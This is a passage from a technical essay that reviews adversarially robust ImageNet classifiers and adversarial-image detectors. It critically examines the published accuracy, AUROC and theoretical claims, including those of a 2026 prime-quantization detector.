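A university group has the resources for the first of these, but projects like the last take thousands of processor-days, even with substantial savings in compute. Wang, Li and colleagues did most of their training on downsized images. For ViT-B/16, pre-training at 112 × 112 pixels instead of 224 × 224 cut compute by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. They estimate that training ViT-g at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as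 much compute.

### The ResNet-50 record

ResNet-50 has the longest record of robust accuracies on ImageNet. The main early entries are the one-step network of Wong and colleagues, a 2019 network that Engstrom and colleagues released with their Robustness library, and a 2020 network from Salman and colleagues' study of whether robust networks adapt better to new tasks. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 4/255. The last column compares each clean accuracy with 76.13%, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

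| ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, one-step | 55.62 | 26.24 | 20.5 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, free | 59.96 | 28.58 | 16.2 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 62.56 | 29.22 | 13.6 |
| Salman and colleagues | 64.02 | 34.96 | 12.1 |
| Mao and colleagues | 65.1 | 34.9 | 11.0 |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | 65.48 | 35.88 | 10.7 |

The methods that take the least compute score worst on both measures. Engstrom's and Salman's networks share an architecture but differ by nearly six points in robust accuracy, so training details account for that gap too.

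Progress since 2020 has been very slow. Wang, Mo and colleagues built their network with Generalist, a method that trains two copies of ResNet-50 side by side, one on clean images and one on attacked images. A third set of weights is a running average of the two. After a warm-up, the trainer periodically copies the averaged weights back into both networks so that they don't drift apart. The user gets only the averaged network, which is no larger than an ordinary ResNet-50.

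Generalist beats Salman's network by 0.92 points of robust accuracy and 1.46 points of clean accuracy. On a test of 5,000 images, the robust lead amounts to 46 images, which is within the margin of error for each figure, although testing both networks on the same images would make the comparison somewhat more precise. Wang, Mo and colleagues also doubled the number of epochs for their ImageNet runs, so the averaging may not account for the whole improvement. Generalist's lead in clean accuracy is only 0.4 points over the ResNet-50 from Mao and colleagues, who used plain adversarial training.

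So a detector on ResNet-50 has a fairly stable rival, with a robust accuracy of about 35% and a clean accuracy of about 65%.

### Better networks, then more data

The large gains came from replacing ResNet-50. Depth alone helps. Mao and colleagues get 41.0% robust accuracy from ResNet-101, which has the same design as ResNet-50 but about twice as many layers. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 69.5%.

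Architecture matters as well as size. Singh and colleagues worked with vision transformers and with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. Both normally begin with a patch stem, a single layer that shrinks the image drastically. They replaced it with a convolutional stem, a series of layers that shrinks the image gradually. Their ConvNeXt-T with this stem has fewer than 30 million weights, close to ResNet-50's 25.6 million, and reaches 49.5% robust accuracy, 14.5 points more than Salman's ResNet-50.

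The next table shows how the newer networks perform. The first four rows come from Singh and colleagues, and the rest come from the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues. Every network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The last two columns show results against attacks limited by other norms, with budgets of 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the picture.

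| Network | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S, patch stem | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Swin-B | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
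| The same ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 × 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-g, trained on web images | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The stem adds 0.9 points of ℓ∞ robustness to ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 to ViT-S. Most of the remaining gain over ResNet-50 must come from the rest of the architecture, the initialisation and the training recipe, but the table does not show how much each contributes.

ViT-g is the largest model trained with AdvXL, the method that Wang, Li and colleagues built to train on far more data. DataComp-1B, their largest source, has about 1.3 billion pictures from the web, a thousand times as many as ImageNet, each with a caption but no class label. They therefore trained the network to match pictures with captions. A text encoder, already trained on captioned pictures, turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce a list close to that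 of the right caption and far from those of the others. During training, the attack alters each picture to move its list away from that of its own caption. To classify an ImageNet photograph, the network compares the photograph's list with the encoded class names.

Smaller experiments help separate the effect of network size from that of data. Robust accuracy here is measured against 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-B to the larger ViT-L raised robust accuracy from 52.5% to 54.7%, and the much larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points. Adding ImageNet-21K, a collection about ten times the size, raised ViT-L to 56.1% with no extra training time, and longer training on the bigger collection raised it to 58.3%. ViT-H reached 60.5% on that data, though its training schedule differed somewhat. A bigger network seems to need more data before its extra size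 helps much, as researchers have also found for language models.

The choice of architecture can also depend on scale. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points when both were trained on ImageNet alone. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points.

### Which record counts

*VanillaBench* lists a different network, MeanSparse Swin-L, as RobustBench's top ImageNet entry, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is almost nine points below the 71.0% that Wang, Li and colleagues report for ViT-g. The two figures differ because ViT-g is not among the 30 ImageNet entries in *VanillaBench*. The highest clean accuracy among those entries is 81.48%, below ViT-g's 83.9%. All but one of the 30 also used no extra training data.

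The published result of 71.0% is higher than the best on that list, 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, on 5,000 validation images as RobustBench does. I would trust their figure about as much as any careful self-reported result, but less than one that outsiders have attacked.

The 62.12% has a problem of its own. MeanSparse is an addition to a network that has already had robust training, and it suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. *VanillaBench* takes its figures from RobustBench's AutoAttack column. In the "best known robust accuracy" column, which also counts outside attacks, MeanSparse does worse on both CIFAR datasets:

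- On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% as best known. The network underneath, without MeanSparse, has 73.71%.
- On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench lists 44.78% and 42.25%. The network underneath has 42.66%.

In both cases the stronger attack computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the MeanSparse step. It removes slightly more than the apparent gain, which suggests that MeanSparse mostly made the gradients harder to follow. A similar drop on ImageNet would lower 62.12% to about 60%, close to the 59.6% of an ordinary robust Swin-L. Until someone shows that the ImageNet gain survives the same attack, 60% is the safer figure for the best network trained on ImageNet alone.

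The choice of test images can move a score by nearly three points. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a robust Swin-L at 62.3% under AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 validation images. What appears to be the same network scores 59.6% on 5,000 images.

### The price in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares each of its 30 ImageNet entries with the published accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. The robust version is 8.52 points less accurate on average (median 7.67). The differences range from a loss of 20.51 points, which matches the one-step ResNet-50, to a gain of 0.39.

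Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of Salman's ResNet-50 on clean photographs from 76.13% to 64.02%, a loss of 12.11 points. Its error rate rises from 23.87% to 35.98%, so it makes about 50% more mistakes. The two accuracies come from different sets of test images. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, the undefended network's accuracy is 76.52%, which makes the loss 12.5 points.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that all mistakes cost the same, that a share p of the photographs carry the strongest attack within the budget, and that the undefended network gets all of those wrong. The robust ResNet-50 then gives more right answers overall if:

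34.96 × p > 12.11 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 26%. With the *VanillaBench* averages, a robust accuracy of 46.69% and a loss of 8.52 points, the threshold is about 15%. Few systems face attacks on close to that scale, so the case for robust training depends on attacks doing much more harm than ordinary mistakes.

The comparison probably understates the accuracy loss for ResNet-50. *VanillaBench* uses the original training recipe for its baselines, and newer recipes give the same architectures higher accuracy. But many of the later robust networks benefited from long training schedules and heavy augmentation.

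Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss of accuracy is inherent, while others have claimed that better training can reconcile accuracy with robustness. Some loss might be expected because a classifier may rely on fine details that are informative in ordinary photographs but easy for an attacker to alter. Mao and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, and found that the robust model's filters largely suppress fine edges and colours.

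The loss in clean accuracy has still shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* rose from 62.56% for 2019 to 77.35% for 2024. ViT-g's 83.9% is well above the clean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50. Someone with enough compute can therefore switch to ViT-g and gain both clean accuracy and robustness, but it has about 40 times as many weights.

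### Larger budgets and other norms

A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the accuracy under attack of Salman's ResNet-50 is at most 34.96% at 8/255, and very likely much lower. This matters for comparisons with detectors, because detection papers often use larger budgets.

An attack in a different norm does more visible damage. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker can move four colour values across their full range, or move all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 picture by about 1.3 steps of 1/255 each. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, the attacker can replace all three colour values in 25 pixels. When a network is trained at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, no value moves by more than four steps.

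Swin-B, for example, classifies 56.2% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, 47.9% under the ℓ2 attack and 23.9% under the ℓ1 attack. The ranking of networks can also change with the norm. ViT-S with a convolutional stem is 8.1 points behind Swin-B under the ℓ∞ attack but ahead of it under the other two. The stem adds 10 to 13 points against each of the unseen ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, far more than it adds against the ℓ∞ attack.

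The size of the budget matters here too, so a claim that ℓ∞ training "transfers to ℓ2" means little without the ℓ2 budget. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested Salman's ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 64/255, about an eighth of the budget in the table, and it still classified 57.3% of images correctly. Including ℓ2 attacks in training raised this only to 59.0%.

Testing on larger images appears to improve robustness in every norm. The ConvNeXt-L in the table gains 1.7 points of ℓ∞ robustness at 320 × 320 pixels without further training. Singh and colleagues found this surprising, since the attacker has twice as many pixels to alter. The gains of 9.2 points for ℓ2 and 11.6 for ℓ1 are harder to interpret, because those budgets stay fixed as the image grows. This makes the attack weaker, which explains part of the improvement.

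The same caution applies to ViT-g, whose training ended on images of 336 × 336 pixels, so the fairest comparison is with the ConvNeXt-L at 320 × 320. ViT-g leads it by 14.2 points for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1, so scale seems to improve robustness to attacks not used in training. ViT-g still misclassifies more than half of the images under the ℓ1 attack.

### Changes that no norm covers

Fog is not a small change in any of these norms. Croce and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 pictures under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in that test, but fog is a bad case for it, so an operator who expects fog should test on foggy pictures.

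More training data does not solve this problem by itself. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their tests included colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, artificial corruptions and artistic renderings. None of the tests used gradients or limited the size of the change. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the change.

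Ten times as much data was associated with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with one 13.4 points lower. Large networks usually train on large datasets, so the two effects overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.5. On that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by about two points.

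These results don't necessarily contradict the AdvXL results, because the experiments tested different things. Wang, Li and colleagues attacked the web images during training and then tested with gradient attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues mostly compared existing networks that had no adversarial training. More data may help a great deal with adversarial training but rather little without it. The quality of the data also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, which trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, slightly better than networks trained on about 155 times as much data.

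Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The network then handled patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Like the ℓ∞ networks, it was robust to some changes similar to those in its training, but not to others that a person would judge just as similar.

Robust networks also differ from people in where they draw the line between classes. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, such as one choosing "lion" and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

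The test's design forces the average agreement to be 50%, because when two networks disagree and a person must pick one of their answers, exactly one network matches the person. The test did show that people did not consistently agree with any one of the four networks. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

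## Building a detector and reading its reported scores

A detector can leave the classifier unchanged, so it avoids the 12-point loss in clean accuracy that robust training causes in a ResNet-50. Two detectors, one from 2021 and one from 2026, have among the best published scores on ImageNet, with AUROCs of 0.97 or more on a ResNet against every attack in their main tests. But those attacks were fixed, and the scores fell when the designers targeted their own detectors, in one case to 0.64.

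### From a signal to an alarm

All the detectors in this section judge one image at a time. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a signal, meaning one or more numbers that tend to differ between clean and attacked images.
2. Fit the detector. Some designs need only clean images, to learn which values are normal. Others train a small classifier to tell clean images from attacked ones.
3. Set the threshold on clean images that played no part in the fitting.
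4. Decide what happens to a flagged image. The system can refuse it, send it to a person or pass it to a slower, robustly trained network.

The attacks used to train and test a detector affect how to interpret its score. A detector trained and tested on PGD images may have learned only what PGD does to an image. A harder test is to train the detector on one attack and try it on others.

Step 3 is simple but needs many images. With 5,000 held-out photographs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 250th highest score. For a target of 0.1%, it is the fifth highest, which a couple of odd photographs can change a lot. Researchers who report only an AUROC skip steps 3 and 4.

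### Prediction change: feature squeezing

An adversarial change is finely tuned to the classifier, so a crude edit to the picture may disrupt that change while hardly affecting an ordinary photograph. Xu, Evans and Qi built a detector on this idea in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They argue that images have far more possible inputs than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to alter an image. Squeezing reduces the number of possible inputs and so limits those options.

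One squeezer reduces the colour depth. Reducing 256 brightness levels to 16 spaces them 17 steps apart, so rounding usually removes a change of four steps. About a quarter of the time, the changed value crosses a rounding boundary and the change becomes a jump of 17 steps. Another squeezer, the median filter, removes isolated spikes by replacing each pixel value with the median of a small patch around it.

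The detector runs the classifier on the original image x and on the squeezed copy x′, and compares the two lists of class probabilities:

s(x) = ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖₁

The score is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after squeezing, and it runs from 0 to 2. A clean panda photograph might get 90% for "panda" before squeezing and 86% after, for a score of about 0.08. An attacked panda photograph might get 95% for "gibbon" and 3% for "panda" before squeezing, and 20% and 70% after, for a score of about 1.5. A detector with several squeezers can use the largest score, since different squeezers catch different attacks.

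Setting the threshold requires only clean images, so the detector does not have to train on any attack. It was also fast in a later comparison on CIFAR-10, taking 0.005 seconds per image, while most of the other detectors took over 0.1 seconds.

The original tests covered five attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Xu and colleagues also limit their claim to such attacks, describing their detector as accurate for "static adversarial examples". In a follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they report detection accuracies of 98.8% on digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change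 that causes an error.

### Distance in feature space: the Mahalanobis detector

A successful attack puts an image in the wrong class, but the image may still produce unusual features, the numbers that the network computes at each layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) describes a detector that measures how far these features lie from those of ordinary images.

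Plain distance would be misleading, because some features vary a lot among clean images and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the normal variation. Take two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 contributes 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance in the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. The method goes in this order:

1. Run the clean training images through the network. At each layer ℓ, compute the mean feature vector μ of every class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together.
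2. For a new image, find the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.
3. Change the image very slightly in the direction that brings it closer to that mean. Lee and colleagues add this step because it improves the separation between clean and unusual inputs.
4. Compute the layer's score for the adjusted image x̂:

M_ℓ = max over c of −(f_ℓ(x̂) − μ_{ℓ,c})ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x̂) − μ_{ℓ,c})

5. Add up the layers with weights α_ℓ, and flag the image if the total Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ is too low.

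Because of the minus sign, a high score means "close to a known class". *Igeood* (2022), which uses this method as a comparison, adds that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, so programmers use an approximation called the pseudo-inverse.

The weights in step 5 come from logistic regression on normal and abnormal images. For adversarial detection, the abnormal images are attacked ones, so the detector is partly fitted to an attack. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) fits the detector on fast gradient sign images, tests it on three other attacks, and reports that it still detects them well. The paper also finds that a version using one overall mean, instead of a mean for each class, does about as well. Detection may therefore depend less on the image's predicted class than the method's design suggests.

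This detector does much worse on ImageNet than on small images. In one comparison, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 0.56 to 0.78 on ImageNet with ResNet-50. One likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 class means, so an image that moves away from its own class mean is seldom far from another.

### Response to noise and gradients

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu et al., 2019) describes a detector that tests each image with random noise and with a gradient attack. Random noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary photograph, but a gradient attack changes it within a few steps. An image that an attacker has only just pushed into the wrong class may change label under noise. If the attacker pushes it further in, it withstands noise but takes unusually many gradient steps to move out again. The attacker therefore has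 to pass two tests, and changes that help with one make the other harder to pass.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, look at the direction of the response instead of its size. They take one small gradient step on the image, aimed at a class k, and record how the network's features move:

Δf(x, k) = f(x after the step) − f(x)

They call this the adversarial gradient direction. For a clean image it stays much the same after a little random noise, and it resembles the direction for a similar photograph of the same class. For an attacked image both resemblances tend to break down. The detector works as follows:

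1. Classify the query image and keep its four most probable classes.
2. Make a noisy copy of it.
3. From a store of clean images, fetch the nearest one in feature space that belongs to the predicted class.
4. For each of the four classes, take one gradient step on each of the three images and record the three directions.
5. Measure the angle between every pair of directions. This gives three similarities per class, or twelve at each layer used.
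6. Feed the similarities to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among decision trees (here 30 of them).

The comparison with the stored photograph works because an attacked panda image labelled "gibbon" still shows a panda, so its path towards a third class differs from that of a real gibbon image. Using four classes instead of one raised AUROC from 0.982 to 0.995 against the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet.

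Wu and colleagues split all 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 10,000 for the store, 20,000 to train the forest and 20,000 for testing. They counted only images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when attacked. They give the perturbation budget as "16 pixels" in the ℓ∞ norm, which presumably means 16/255, four times the RobustBench limit.

The next table gives the detectors' AUROCs for ResNet-50. Each detector that needs fitting was fitted and tested on the same attack. The ADef attack slightly deforms the image instead of adding a pattern to it, and the Boundary attack uses only the classifier's final decisions.

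| Detector | Fast gradient sign | ADef | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, one draw | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.541 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.563 | 0.779 |
| Gradient directions | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The 98.6% in the paper's abstract is an average over two ImageNet networks. The detector averages 99.8% on ResNet-50 and 97.4% on DenseNet-121, where its lowest score is 91.0%, against Carlini–Wagner. It transfers between attacks very well on ResNet-50 but noticeably less well on DenseNet-121. When the forest was trained only on fast gradient sign images, the ResNet-50 scores hardly changed, but the Carlini–Wagner score on DenseNet-121 fell to 83.7%.

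The rival methods in the table are simplified. The noise row uses only the noise half of the detector from Hu and colleagues and leaves out the count of gradient steps, so its near-chance scores are weak evidence of how the full method would perform. The median filter is one squeezer from a larger set. The ImageNet store held only about ten images per class, and if the Mahalanobis baseline took its class means from there, it had far less data than the 1,281 training images per class that Lee's method would normally use.

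Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they ran PGD to both fool the classifier and raise all the similarity scores, with changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range (about 25/255). AUROC fell to 0.641 at one learning rate and 0.625 at another. The attack also became harder, fooling the classifier on only 54% and 60% of the images. They present this as a success because the noise baseline did worse, at 0.53, but an AUROC of 0.64 is still much closer to guessing than to 0.998. The budget was larger than in the main test, which accounts for some unknown part of the fall.

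### Scores from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. This also teaches it to estimate ∇ log p(x), the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Statisticians call this quantity the score, but it is unrelated to a detector's suspicion score.

Zhang and colleagues used it in 2023 for a detector called EPS-AD, after its signal, the expected perturbation score. A single score for a single image is not very informative, so the detector adds noise at many levels t and averages:

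EPS(x) = average over t of ∇ log p_t(x_t)

Here x_t is the image with noise of level t, and p_t is the distribution of real images with that much noise. The detector then measures how far the result lies from the results for a set of clean images, using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples by the average similarity of their members. The idea is that a small adversarial pattern, even an invisible one, makes the image less probable as a photograph.

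Because the diffusion model learns from clean images, the signal does not depend on any attack or on the classifier, but the method requires a second large network. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that timed feature squeezing, EPS-AD took 0.115 seconds per image and used 11.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 0.17 gigabytes for feature squeezing.

Independent testers measured AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98 for EPS-AD against six attacks on ImageNet, with ResNet-18 as the classifier. EPS-AD was by far the strongest of the older detectors in their comparison.

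### Agreement among augmented neighbours

A crop, a flip or a shift in colour should not change what a photograph shows. BEYOND, which He and colleagues published in 2024 under the title *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, makes many such copies of an image and calls them its neighbours. It passes them through a self-supervised network, which has learned features without labels by training on altered copies of the same pictures. Then it makes two checks:

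- how many neighbours get the same label as the original image
- how similar the neighbours' features are to those of the original

A clean image agrees with its neighbours, which are randomly edited copies of it, on both checks. An attacked image tends not to, because the edits disturb the adversarial pattern and reveal the original content. The method resembles feature squeezing, but it makes many random edits instead of a few fixed ones and uses a separate network to judge the edited copies. The checks need thresholds but no attacked training images.

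BEYOND has no ImageNet score in the comparison that covers EPS-AD, because the testers judged that training a self-supervised network on ImageNet would take too much compute. They found no public code, so they wrote their own version, which had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Those figures are weak evidence against the method, since a reimplementation can easily miss details that matter.

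### The current case: prime quantization

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, which also introduces their own detector. They claim the first theoretical guarantees for when detection must succeed. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space with its neighbours in a second space, made by rounding pixel values to prime numbers.

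The rounding takes each value between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 10^k, drops the fraction and moves to the prime just below or just above. A secret bit for each position decides which. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The whole detector runs like this:

1. Compute the image's features and its prime-rounded version.
2. In each space, find the eight nearest reference images, and also the nearest of a set of cluster centres that summarise the clean training data.
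3. Compare the two groups of neighbours by their positions and by their class labels. At each of the two scales this gives three numbers, so six in all.
4. Feed the six numbers to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which answers "clean" or "adversarial".

Step 3 needs a way to compare groups of points that live in different spaces. Kaul and colleagues use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which ignores where the points are and looks only at the distances among them:

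GW² = minimum over matchings of the average of (d(a, a′) − d(b, b′))²

Here a and a′ are two neighbours in feature space, and b and b′ are the points matched to them in the prime space. If the two groups have the same shape, the distance is zero.

The expected signal is a mismatch between an image's neighbours in feature space and its neighbours in the prime space. An attack moves the image's features into another class, which changes its neighbours in feature space. But the attack barely changes the pixels, so the neighbours in the prime space should stay roughly the same.

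The next table gives AUROCs on ImageNet with ResNet-18. PGD and Square Attack had budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. The patch attack replaces a small square of the picture. AdvAD, a recent attack, uses a diffusion process to make very faint changes. PGN and BSR make adversarial images that transfer well between networks.

| Detector | PGD | Square | Patch | AdvAD | PGN | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
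| Prime quantization | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| EPS-AD | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lead over EPS-AD is modest, and there is no lead on PGD. The ImageNet tests do not include AutoAttack, although the CIFAR-10 tests do.

The support vector machine needs attacked images to train on, and the main results probably come from training and testing on the same attack. If there were as many clean images as attacked ones, the published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate from almost zero for PGD to about 6% for PGN. A fixed detector would have the same false-positive rate every time on the same clean images, so either the detector or the clean images must have changed between attacks. In a separate test that did not use ImageNet,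 Kaul and colleagues trained on fast gradient sign and PGD images and tested on four other attacks. Accuracy was still 93.5% to 97.5%.

### How far to trust the baselines

The near-chance AUROCs in the Mahalanobis row should not count for much, because the detector seems to have been set up wrongly. In the same ImageNet tests it has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an accuracy of exactly 50.00% against all six attacks, so it flagged every image, clean or not. Its threshold was meant to allow false alarms on 15% of clean images, so even with a useless signal it should have flagged only about 15% of all images. The earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues also found the method weak on ImageNet, but not this weak.

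Some of the other baseline accuracies and AUROCs are inconsistent with each other. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector with accuracy A at some threshold must have an AUROC of at least 2A − 1. On CIFAR-10, Kaul and colleagues give the Mahalanobis detector an accuracy of 89.1% against Square Attack, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.78, but they report 0.55. On ImageNet, they give MagNet, an older detector that tries to reconstruct each image, an accuracy of 91.0% against PGD. This implies an AUROC of at least 0.82, but they report 0.68. The accuracy and the AUROC may come from different scores, or one of them may be a mistake.

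The size of the new detector's lead over the older methods, other than EPS-AD, is therefore not well established. The new detector's own figures are unaffected, and they roughly agree with one another.

### What the prime rounding contributes

With k = 4, the rounding cannot absorb even the smallest change to a normal image. One brightness step out of 255 is about 39 units, and neighbouring primes in that range are at most 36 apart, so a single step always reaches a different prime. Kaul and colleagues nevertheless say that the rounding absorbs small changes, so that an attacked image and its original look alike in the prime space. They acknowledge that typical attack budgets are larger than anything the rounding can absorb, and argue that crossing to another prime also creates a detectable mismatch.

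The paper's own sensitivity test suggests that the rounding hardly matters. Accuracy stays between about 95.4% and 95.7% as k goes from 3 to 8. At k = 8, pixel values are on a scale of 100 million and the primes are about 18 apart on average, so rounding moves a value by roughly a ten-millionth of its range. The "prime space" image is then practically identical to the original, and the detector works just as well.

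A simpler explanation is that the detector compares neighbours in feature space with neighbours in pixel space, which is a reasonable signal but requires no number theory. Accuracy fell from 94% to 62% when Kaul and colleagues replaced the primes with a uniform grid, which seems to contradict this explanation. But a uniform grid as fine as the primes at k = 8 would give nearly the same result, so the grid in that test was probably much coarser.

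### What the theorems need

The central theorem gives a minimum for the mismatch between the two spaces when someone has attacked the image:

GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) × (γ − D)² if γ > D, and otherwise only GW² ≥ 0

γ and θ are defined by splitting the image's neighbours in feature space into an inner and an outer group. γ is the gap between the two groups' distances from the image, and θ is the share of neighbours in the outer group. D is the largest distance between any two neighbours in the prime space. If the minimum score for adversarial images is higher than the maximum for clean images, a threshold between the two makes no mistakes.

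Everything depends on γ being large for every attacked image, and the theorems do not establish that. Their main assumption is an upper limit on how far an attack moves the features:

average of (feature shift)² ≤ d σ² ε²

Here d is the number of dimensions and σ² is a constant for the network. But a guarantee of detection requires a lower limit, because an attacker may move the features only a little, or in a way that looks harmless. Kaul and colleagues do derive a lower limit for γ, which equals the gap for the clean image minus twice the largest shift the attack can cause. That limit shrinks as the budget grows, yet they conclude that the margin between clean and attacked images grows in proportion to d σ² ε². I can't see how that follows from an upper limit on the shift.

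The margin theorem defines the margin as the larger of two differences or zero, so the theorem holds even when the margin is zero. It guarantees few errors only when the margin is positive, which has to be checked by experiment.

Two more assumptions limit the result. The feature shift is bounded only on average, whereas an attacker picks the worst change available. The bounds on attacked neighbourhoods also assume that the image keeps the same nearest neighbours after the attack. In feature space, this rules out the jump to another class's neighbours that the detector looks for.

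The theorems do not limit an attacker who knows the rule, because no assumption in the proofs prevents such an attacker from finding a wrong label with a small γ. Kaul and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing the guarantees as local and dependent on explicit assumptions, though they write of "unavoidable geometric inconsistencies" in the abstract.

### The detector's own adaptive test

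Kaul and colleagues did test an attacker who knows the classifier, the detector's design and the rounding method, but not the secret bits. This attacker guesses many sets of bits b and uses PGD to solve:

maximise L(θ, x, y) − λ × average over b of C(x, x₀; b)

The first term is the usual loss. C measures how far the attacked image x has moved from the clean image x₀ in feature space and in the prime space, and λ sets the weight of C. A second version doubles the weight on the feature-space distance.

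In an adaptive test on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small grayscale images, one of clothes and one of Japanese characters, detection accuracy fell from about 98% to between 84% and 90%. There is no adaptive result for ImageNet.

An accuracy of 84% overstates the share of attacks the detector caught, because it also counts clean images. If half the test images were clean and the detector still got 98% of those right, it caught only 70% of the attacks. At 90% accuracy, it caught 82%. Under those assumptions, attackers who knew the detector's design escaped detection 18% to 30% of the time, up from around 3%.

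A stronger attack seems quite possible. Penalty C keeps the attacked image's features close to the clean image's, but the classifier computes its label from those features, so the penalty makes it harder to change the label, which is the attacker's main aim. To pass the detector, an image only needs six numbers to fall on the clean side of a boundary, and an attacker could target those numbers directly. That would require a smooth approximation of the rounding and the neighbour search, much like the approximation that removed most of MeanSparse's apparent gain.

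The secret bits also provide little protection. An attacker who guesses every bit at random still gets nearly the same prime image as the defender, because with k = 4 a wrong guess changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness step.

### Reading a score of 0.99

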